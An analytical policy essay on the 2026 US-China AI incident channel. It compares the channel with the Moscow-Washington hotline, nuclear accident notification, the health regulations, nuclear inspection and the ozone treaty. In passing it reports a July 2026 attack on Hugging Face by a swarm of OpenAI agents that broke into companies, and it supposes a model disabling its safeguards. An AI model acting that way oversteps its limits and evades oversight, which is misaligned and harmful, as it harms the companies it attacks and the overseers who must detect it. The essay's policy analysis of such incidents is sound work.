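After Xi's visit to Washington ended on 25 September, each government published its own list of results. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American wording, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese version.

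| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The two versions are similar enough to show that both governments made the same basic promise, but the difference in names could still cause trouble. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", but that the Chinese government did not use the term in its own list. Anyone who took the term in the scientists' sense, as AI far beyond human ability, would conclude that no incident so far had qualified.

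Vague wording can help governments to agree. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) describes the result of the May summit as "a mutually useful ambiguity". Such ambiguity is much less useful to an official who has to decide quickly whether to send a warning.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent announced a more specific understanding that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

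The two rules differ, since a drone that chose its own target in a minor clash would break the first but might satisfy the second. Bessent's account is also the only source for the understanding. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control at all times and called for closer communication about its risks, but it does not mention military decisions or the incident channel. The 2024 principle about nuclear weapons was a narrower but firmer commitment, because Biden and Xi had both affirmed it.

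### What the governments have not published

By early December neither government had announced that the channel was working. The public still does not know three basic things about it:

- what kind of incident should trigger an alert
- who staffs the channel on each side
- what a government must do when it receives an alert

Berkowitz pointed out the first gap in September, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported in mid-November that the other two remained. In a speech on the dialogue a week earlier, Bessent said that the channel was for "serious incidents" and that the two sides also expected to compare ways of testing models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

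Officials may have settled more in private. But AI companies will usually be the first to know about an accident, and they cannot pass on the right information quickly if nobody has told them what to report. The September agreement is therefore a commitment, with no public sign that it has been implemented.

### The Moscow-Washington hotline

The 1963 hotline shows that a channel can be useful with few rules. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a short memorandum on 20 June that created a direct link "for use in time of emergency". The memorandum did not define an emergency or require either country to send messages or reply to them. It did require each country to keep the link running and deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government.

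An annex dealt with the equipment. The link was a teleprinter, not the red telephone many people imagine. Its cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. The link opened on 30 August, ten weeks after the signing.

Szilard suggested a direct line to Khrushchev when they met in New York in October 1960. Jess Gorkin, an American magazine editor, also campaigned for one. The two governments were persuaded to build it only by the Cuban missile crisis, during which an important message could take half a day to arrive. Kingdon describes this pattern, in which a crisis leads governments to adopt a proposal that already exists.

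The hotline was first used in a crisis in June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The American and Soviet leaders exchanged about 20 messages in less than a week. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

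The two governments added a trigger later, in a 1971 agreement to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. So the lack of a published trigger is no reason to delay the AI channel, provided the two sides keep working to define one.

A hotline is useless if nobody answers, and the United States and China have a poor record of reaching each other in a crisis. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. An official who answers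 before the leadership has agreed on a position risks saying the wrong thing, so silence may be safer for the official even when it is dangerous for the country. The AI channel would be more reliable if each side named someone with the authority to give at least a first reply.

### Chernobyl and the duty to notify

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April. By then workers at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear power station more than 1,000 kilometres away, had detected radioactive particles, and Swedish diplomats had asked Moscow for an explanation.

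Soviet officials had several reasons to stay silent. An admission would embarrass the government and its nuclear industry and might cause panic, and secrecy about nuclear accidents was normal. Managers at the plant had also played down the damage in their reports to Moscow. Even a more open government relying on those reports would have been slow to warn its neighbours.

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. They could work so fast partly because experts had already worked out what a warning should contain, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had published voluntary guidelines in 1985. Few governments had shown much interest in binding rules before the accident.

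The convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and could matter for another country's safety. The country where it happened must "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected, either directly or through the IAEA, and give the time, place and nature of the accident. It must then send what it knows about the cause, the release and the weather, and keep its reports up to date. Every member names a contact point available at all hours. The IAEA must pass on any notice it receives.

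The convention has no inspectors or penalties, and the country that had the accident is the first to judge whether it could matter abroad. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106. Measurements and weather data pointed to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel at a plant called Mayak. Russian officials denied that an accident had happened there, and no country reported one. It is unclear whether the convention required a notice, because the levels elsewhere in Europe were too low to threaten anyone's health.

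Radioactive material that drifts across borders can be detected abroad, as Chernobyl's fallout was at Sweden's Forsmark plant. An AI system that breaks into a foreign company may also leave traces there, which is how Hugging Face came to report the July intrusion before OpenAI did. But if a model disabled its safeguards and stayed inside its developer's network, foreign governments would have no comparable signal to detect.

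### Four questions about an outbreak

The International Health Regulations deal more carefully with how to decide what to report. Until 2005 they covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. SARS, a new disease, appeared in southern China in November 2002. China did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) until February 2003, but this delay did not break the regulations. Governments then rewrote the regulations to cover unfamiliar dangers.

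Annex 2 of the revised regulations asks four questions about an event:

1. Is its impact on public health serious?
2. Is it unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk that it will lead to restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. It must also report even a single case of any of four diseases, including smallpox and SARS. Each country has an office that the WHO can reach at any time. The WHO can also follow up reports from other sources, and the country should give at least an initial reply within 24 hours.

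These rules did not prevent delay in Wuhan. On 31 December 2019 the WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases from a notice on the city health commission's website. It asked China for information the next day and received some on 3 January. That day, Wuhan police reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about the illness, and national health officials told laboratories not to publish findings about it without permission. A team in Shanghai released the virus's genome without permission on 11 January.

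Local officials had an incentive to avoid bad news because the city and the province were holding their annual political meetings that month. The 24-hour reporting deadline did little to counter this, since the 24 hours begin only after a government has assessed an event, and people who fear the result can delay the assessment or withhold information from their superiors.

Prompt reporting can also harm the country that reports. South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of the Covid-19 virus in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. The South African government complained that the bans punished the country for being good at sequencing viruses.

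Suppose a government would lose 10 units of trade or prestige by reporting an accident, and 30 if it were caught hiding one. Hiding the accident would then mean a smaller loss on average whenever the chance of getting caught was below one in three. If a confidential channel cut the loss from reporting to 3, that would be true only when the chance was below one in ten. This is an argument for keeping the first AI alerts private and for having both governments promise not to use them as grounds for new sanctions.

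### How the arrangements compare

| | Hotline (1963) | Nuclear accident convention (1986) | Health regulations (2005) | US-China AI channel (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An undefined "emergency" | A release that could affect another country's safety | Two yes answers, or one of four diseases | Not published |
| Deadline | None | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after assessment | Not published |
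| Who handles messages | A terminal in each capital | Named contact points | A national office in each country | Not published |
| Receiver's duty | Deliver the message to the head of government | The IAEA informs other countries | The WHO assesses the event and offers help | Not published |

The nuclear and health rules depend on an international body that receives notices and can press for information when a government has not sent one. The AI channel has no such body, so it is more like the hotline. A government that suspects an unreported accident can only ask the other government directly.

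### An illustration: the July 2026 breaches

No AI agreement contains a test like the one in Annex 2. The following version is only an illustration and applies such a test to the July breaches. Lim and Kok report that a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in those breaches.

| Question adapted for AI | Answer for July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Is the actual or likely harm serious? | Arguable: the agents broke into at least two companies, but Hugging Face contained the attack on its systems |
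| Is the incident unusual or unexpected? | Yes: OpenAI called it unprecedented |
| Is there a significant risk that it will affect systems in other countries? | Yes: the agents had reached the open internet |
| Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict the model or service? | Unclear at the time |

Two answers are clearly yes, so the United States would have had to notify China even if its officials thought the harm was minor.

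The timing is more awkward because Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. If American officials had assessed it that day, their notice would have been due by 17 July, four days before OpenAI said publicly that the agents were its own. They could have reported only that autonomous agents of unknown origin had attacked an American company. Even that could have been valuable, because Beijing could have checked its own laboratories and, if the agents were not Chinese, said so before anyone in Washington drew the wrong conclusion. If the officials had waited until they were certain, Beijing could have learned the same information from the press.

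An AI rule should therefore allow an incomplete first notice followed by updates, as the nuclear convention does. It also needs a short deadline for companies. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, and if a developer took all 15, the US government could have nothing to send for two weeks.

The same test would have given three yes answers out of four for Mythos in April, because the model's ability to find flaws in widely used software was serious, unusual and certain to matter in other countries. But nothing had gone wrong, and the US government would have been very unlikely to send a detailed notice that told a rival about weaknesses nobody had yet repaired. Negotiators could avoid this problem by limiting the channel to accidents and attacks and leaving newly discovered capabilities to the dialogue. The channel would then carry incident alerts, but not the demonstrations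 and forecasts that make up most of researchers' warnings.

### Whether narrow talks are enough

MacCarthy and Schonander want a modest dialogue in which technical experts from both governments regularly compare how they test models for a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks, help with weapons and failures in critical infrastructure. Neither side would have to trade concessions. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, calls this acting "in parallel".

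The main advantage of parallel action is that it needs no inspectors. If China adopts a better test because it is useful to China, the United States does not have to check that China kept a promise. Singer would start with methods for testing models and for organising "red teams", people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. He would not let either side reveal how it gets models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge that could make biological risks worse. He also thinks the chances are better than in 2024, because Chinese researchers have begun running their own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said results from the Shanghai AI Lab were similar to his company's.

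There is already some evidence that keeping the subject narrow protects the talks. On 16 November the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, and three days later the two presidents still discussed AI safety. Talks that traded access to chips for safety measures would probably have stalled.

Critics of this approach can reply that talks without concessions will not slow a race. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would probably place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, wants the two governments to define red lines for dangers such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and military escalation. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the notification system would be easy to achieve but would do little to reduce competition,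 because companies on both sides would keep seeking an advantage.

Distrust may also limit what the experts can tell each other. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators attributed American interest in AI talks to fear that China was gaining an advantage. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on incident reporting and testing, but warned in May that China would not accept risk frameworks defined by the United States alone.

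MacCarthy and Schonander answer that red lines may come later, once the two sides have built some trust. The seismologists' work that went into the 1996 test ban treaty is an encouraging precedent, but it took twenty years, and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* believe that AI companies may be close to automating their own research. Narrow talks are worth having because they take little effort and could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. But if the employees are right about the pace, such talks are a poor substitute for limits on development.

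In July, MacCarthy and Schonander thought that Triolo's proposal for a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines was more than anyone could reasonably expect from the next phase of talks. Two months later, Washington and Beijing agreed to the incident channel he had proposed, but not to the red lines. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could name the officials who will staff the channel and publish a first definition of a serious incident without slowing the development of any model or revealing how one works.

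## Comparative studies: how far nuclear and biological precedents apply to AI

Negotiators who want an AI incident channel can copy much of the Moscow-Washington hotline, because a message line works the same way whatever the two sides discuss. Copying an inspection system is riskier, because governments designed nuclear inspections around the physical properties of uranium.

### What researchers borrow from nuclear history

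*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for publications in English, then followed up their references. The review includes only works that are mainly about AI, engage with a nuclear case or theory, and make recommendations. They cover the early years of nuclear weapons, rivalry between states, international institutions, and domestic safety rules.

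Some of these researchers borrow concepts, as when *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adapts mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which no country dares to seek dominance because its rivals could sabotage its AI infrastructure. Others look for warnings in the precedents. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that spies got secrets out of even the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, and concludes that a leading AI developer should not postpone safety work in the hope that it will still have a long lead over its rivals at the end. The 1946 plans for international control of atomic energy also make similarly ambitious proposals for AI seem less absurd.

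The same researchers name many limits to these comparisons. AI is software, private companies lead its development, it changes very quickly, and no event like Hiroshima has created agreement about its dangers. Nobody can rerun history, also, to find out what a better plan than Baruch's would have achieved.

Hatz's criteria probably favour supporters of the analogy, because a scholar who thinks nuclear history has little to teach is unlikely to write a paper that draws many lessons from it. The review is therefore better evidence of how people use the analogy than of whether it holds. However, most works on an "IAEA for AI", a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, stress the problems with the idea.

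### Computing power and uranium

Building a nuclear bomb takes fissile material and training a frontier AI model takes large numbers of advanced chips, both of which are hard to make. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore recommends that governments treat these chips like enriched uranium. Chips look easier to control in one respect, the number of manufacturers. Belfield (2025) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

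*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that chips are harder for border guards to detect than nuclear material because chips are not radioactive. A finished model is also just a file, so anyone who downloads its weights, the numbers that training produces, can skip the training. Stealing a bomb design still leaves the thief needing uranium or plutonium.

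The most important difference is that AI developers need less and less computing power to reach the same ability, because researchers keep finding more efficient methods. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, a figure that depends on physics and changes little. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the computation needed for a given AI ability falls about sixfold every year. If the uranium requirement fell at that rate, it would be about 4 kilograms after one year and 120 grams after three.

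Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older estimate of threefold a year and estimates 16- to 60-fold a year for developers who are catching up. The table shows how long it would take at each rate for a model that now needs 10^26 operations to need only 10^25.

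| Yearly fall in computation needed | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 operations |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months |
| 6 times | 15 months |
| 16 times | 10 months |
| 60 times | 7 months |

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. That progress helped keep most of Anthropic's 2026 models below 10^26 operations, which by Belfield's figures is less than five times the number used for GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023. Algorithms have improved significantly, and Belfield wrote in 2024 that such improvement would make proposals based on computing power "much less motivating".

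Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face breach outside regulation, according to IT之家. McCandlish expects a lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the proposal to lower it harder to dismiss as self-serving.

This doesn't make controls on computing power useless. The opening post of backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum discussion, called Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power, because clusters too small to monitor might soon be dangerous. Another user replied that Anthropic was describing most of its models, not all, and guessed that the strongest had needed more computing power. Anthropic has not published figures for individual models, so this guess is unconfirmed.

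Researchers also need computing power to discover better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of progress is proportional to

*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45,

where *L* is research labour and *C* is the computing power available for research. Halving *C* would slow progress by about 27%. An agreement could therefore limit a company's total research computing instead of each training run. But the company could make up the loss with 76% more labour, and AI systems may soon supply that labour cheaply.

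### How much time restraint by the leaders buys

If the leading companies stopped, others would catch up. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured each major open-weight model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the usual lag at about four months.

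If these developers kept up their pace while the leaders paused, anyone could download a model as good as today's best public one in about three or four months. By comparison, the Soviet Union needed four years to match the first American nuclear test.

The AI figure is rough. The leading companies may have better models that they have not released, which would make their lead longer. Their followers also learn from them and might slow down if the leaders paused. Still, a pause by a few American companies would probably gain months. That is long enough to patch a lot of software, but it may be too short to negotiate a treaty. Even the negotiators of the ozone treaty, who worked unusually fast, needed nine months of formal talks. To gain more time, the leaders would have to get open-weight developers, especially the Chinese ones, to join the pause.

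### What an IAEA for AI could inspect

The IAEA sets safeguards, inspects nuclear sites and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would do the same for AI and could grow out of the AI summits and the network of government testing institutes. Under this proposal, only countries that followed the agency's rules could import the most advanced chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes the bargain behind such ideas. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful technology and a promise that countries with nuclear weapons would disarm. A similar offer is less attractive in AI when a country can download a nearly equivalent model a few months later, although it would still need chips to run that model on a large scale.

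*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows the IAEA's distinction between checking that a country's declaration is correct and checking that it is complete. In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea's declaration was incorrect when samples showed that it had extracted plutonium more often than it admitted. Iraq's declaration was incomplete, and although inspectors visited its declared sites throughout the 1980s, they learned the extent of its secret weapons programme only after the 1991 Gulf War.

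Inspectors could already do some of the checks needed at declared AI sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement. Inspectors could visit a data centre, count its chips, measure its electricity use and read the billing records of cloud companies. Software can also distinguish AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it on an operator who is trying to hide something.

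Inspectors would want a tamper-resistant meter on every chip to confirm how much computation a developer had used. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and another four years to get it into enough data centres. Today's chips count their operations, but engineers designed those counters to find faults, and an owner could interfere with them.

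Undeclared chips and training runs would be harder to find. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so inspectors who watched only them would miss most of it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that some chips may be in military facilities. A developer could also divide a training run among several cloud companies. Ansari mentions a calculation that the developers of BLOOM, an older open model, could have disguised its training as 58 separate small jobs.

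People may be a better source of evidence than machines for verifying AI agreements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes interviews and whistleblower programmes as likely to work for a wide range of claims. The nuclear record supports this. According to *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme depended partly on intelligence agencies and informants.

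Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that AI capabilities have no physical equivalent. Even a perfect count of chips would not show what a model can do. In Kaplan's data, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but 3.7 scored 140 on Anthropic's capability index and 3.5 scored 130. An inspector who measured only pretraining, the first stage of training, would have seen almost no progress.

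Inspectors may also be unable to publish what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is one of the closest things to an inspection of a frontier developer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had extensive access and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers advance faster. A company would presumably be far more guarded with inspectors from a rival country, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman found in arms control.

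Developers might reveal less confidential information by reporting summary figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. International inspectors could ask every developer for the same figures, but they would need enough access to check them.

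### Companies and the pace of change

Governments owned their nuclear weapons programmes, so a treaty bound the people in charge of them. With AI, a government has to control companies first, and the US government has so far preferred voluntary promises. Belfield assumed that frontier training would become too expensive for all but the world's biggest companies, and so expected that rules would need to cover only five to ten of them, few enough for an agreement. If better algorithms keep lowering the cost, more companies will be able to train frontier models, and the rules will have to cover them too.

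Nuclear institutions also had more time. The IAEA opened twelve years after Hiroshima, and its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Ansari expects the most useful chip-based methods to take six to eight years or more. Governments could require these methods fairly easily while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, but that concentration might end between 2032 and 2036. Governments would have to start soon, before they know which kind of agreement the methods will support.

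### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol, often described as the most successful environmental treaty, also began with a research alert. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet radiation. Their warning was a forecast, since nobody had yet measured any ozone loss.

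The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but few countries followed, and manufacturers disputed the science. The US National Academy of Sciences also kept changing its forecast of eventual ozone loss, from about 7% in 1976 to more than 16% in 1979 and 2–4% in 1984.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third each spring. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

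Governments were already cooperating on the ozone layer when they signed a framework convention in March 1985, two months before the Antarctic paper reported the hole. The hole probably made the later talks on the Montreal Protocol more urgent without settling the scientific argument, since scientists confirmed that CFCs were causing it only around the time of the signing.

Restricting CFCs was also cheap. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. American companies that expected restrictions at home wanted their European competitors to face the same ones. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits more than a hundred times as large, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The United States would have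 gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, so it did not face a prisoners' dilemma. Trade restrictions discouraged other countries from staying out, and poorer members got ten extra years to comply and, later, financial help.

The Montreal Protocol reached the highest level of effect. Members tightened it several times, stratospheric chlorine fell, and scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover around 2066.

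AI has nothing quite like DuPont's substitutes for CFCs. Refrigerator buyers didn't care which gas cooled their food, but people who pay for a frontier model want its abilities, which are also the source of the danger. The ozone case is more encouraging for rules about how developers build AI. If two designs are about equally useful but people can read the reasoning of only one, governments could restrict the other without users losing much. Funding research on safer designs would then make an AI agreement easier to accept, as substitutes did for the Montreal Protocol.

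### The cases side by side

| Case | What outsiders could detect | Who had to hold back | Visible harm | Cost of restraint | Speed of change | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy, 1939–40 | Published papers | A few laboratories | None | Moderate | Fast | Implementation in one country |
| International control of the bomb, 1946 | Mines and plants, with inspectors | Rival governments | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Very high | Fast | Official agenda |
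| Partial test ban, 1963 | Tests above ground | Three governments | Fallout | Low | Moderate | Lower risk |
| Gene splicing, 1974–75 | Published work | A few laboratories | None | Low | Fast | Implementation |
| CFCs, 1974–87 | Production, trade and gas in the air | Chemical companies and their customers | Ozone hole | Low | Slow | Lower risk |
| Bird flu, 2012–13 | Published work | A few laboratories | None from the research | Low | Moderate | Implementation |
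| Mirror life, since 2024 | Published work and some purchases | A few laboratories | None | Low | Slow | Implementation by some funders |
| Limits on frontier AI, since 2023 | Data centres, but not their work | Companies in rival countries | Computer break-ins | Very high | Very fast | Official agenda; commitments by companies |

The two alerts that demonstrably lowered a risk both concerned a harm that people could see. In both cases, the proposed measure required little sacrifice and outsiders could check compliance. Where nobody had seen any harm, restraint depended on small groups of scientists who could wait without losing much. Limits on frontier AI most resemble the failed 1946 attempt at international control of atomic energy.

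The two nuclear proposals involving governments had opposite results, so the technology alone does not decide the outcome. Giving up the bomb would have required the Soviet Union and the United States to sacrifice a great deal, while moving tests underground required them to sacrifice little. Likewise, an AI incident channel or a shared containment standard would require much less sacrifice than a limit on development, so its prospects are better.

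### The alarms that drop out of history

Eight cases are too few to prove a pattern, and because these eight are famous, they may not be typical. Suppose scientists issued 100 alerts and 10 led to a useful measure. If historians remember eight of those successes but only eight of the 90 other alerts, half of the remembered alerts will have succeeded, compared with one in ten of all alerts. The famous cases are still useful for showing how an alert succeeded.

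Mistaken alarms are especially easy to leave out of comparisons, because the feared disaster never happened. In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a swine flu virus that seemed to be related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. Federal health scientists warned that the virus might return the following winter, and in March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. The virus never spread beyond the base, but more than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials stopped the programme because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis.

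The vaccine cannot explain why no pandemic came, because most other countries did not vaccinate their populations and had none either.

Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg studied the decision to vaccinate for the US government in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). They criticised the experts' overconfidence in a theory based on little evidence, and thought officials had decided too much too early. The government could have ordered the vaccine in March and waited for signs of an epidemic before using it. The Fort Dix outbreak involved a natural virus, not a new technology, but the lesson applies to AI alerts. Researchers can ask governments to prepare a measure immediately, and can specify what evidence should trigger its use. If the danger does not appear, the burden on the public will be smaller and researchers will find it easier to be heard next time.

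### The case for using analogies anyway

Defenders of the nuclear analogy can accept most of these objections. Hatz argues that the differences between the two technologies often make the comparison useful. Working out why the IAEA's methods would fail on AI shows what a new agency would need. Policymakers already compare AI with nuclear weapons, so scholars who refused to discuss the comparison would leave them with a cruder one.

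Hatz reports that Mauricio Baker, who studied the verification of nuclear arms control, thinks enough preparation could reduce the verification problems in AI to a level that nuclear inspectors have successfully managed. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* adds that the world has produced large amounts of nuclear power without any nuclear terrorism, and that nuclear institutions probably deserve some of the credit.

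Nuclear history is worth searching for ideas, but an idea that worked there may not work for AI. Finding out takes a trial, like the joint American and Soviet measurements of nuclear explosions in 1988. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests similar pilot studies for AI, in which inspectors would try to measure how much computing power somebody had used. Two governments could start with one data centre each and a training run that neither needs to keep secret.
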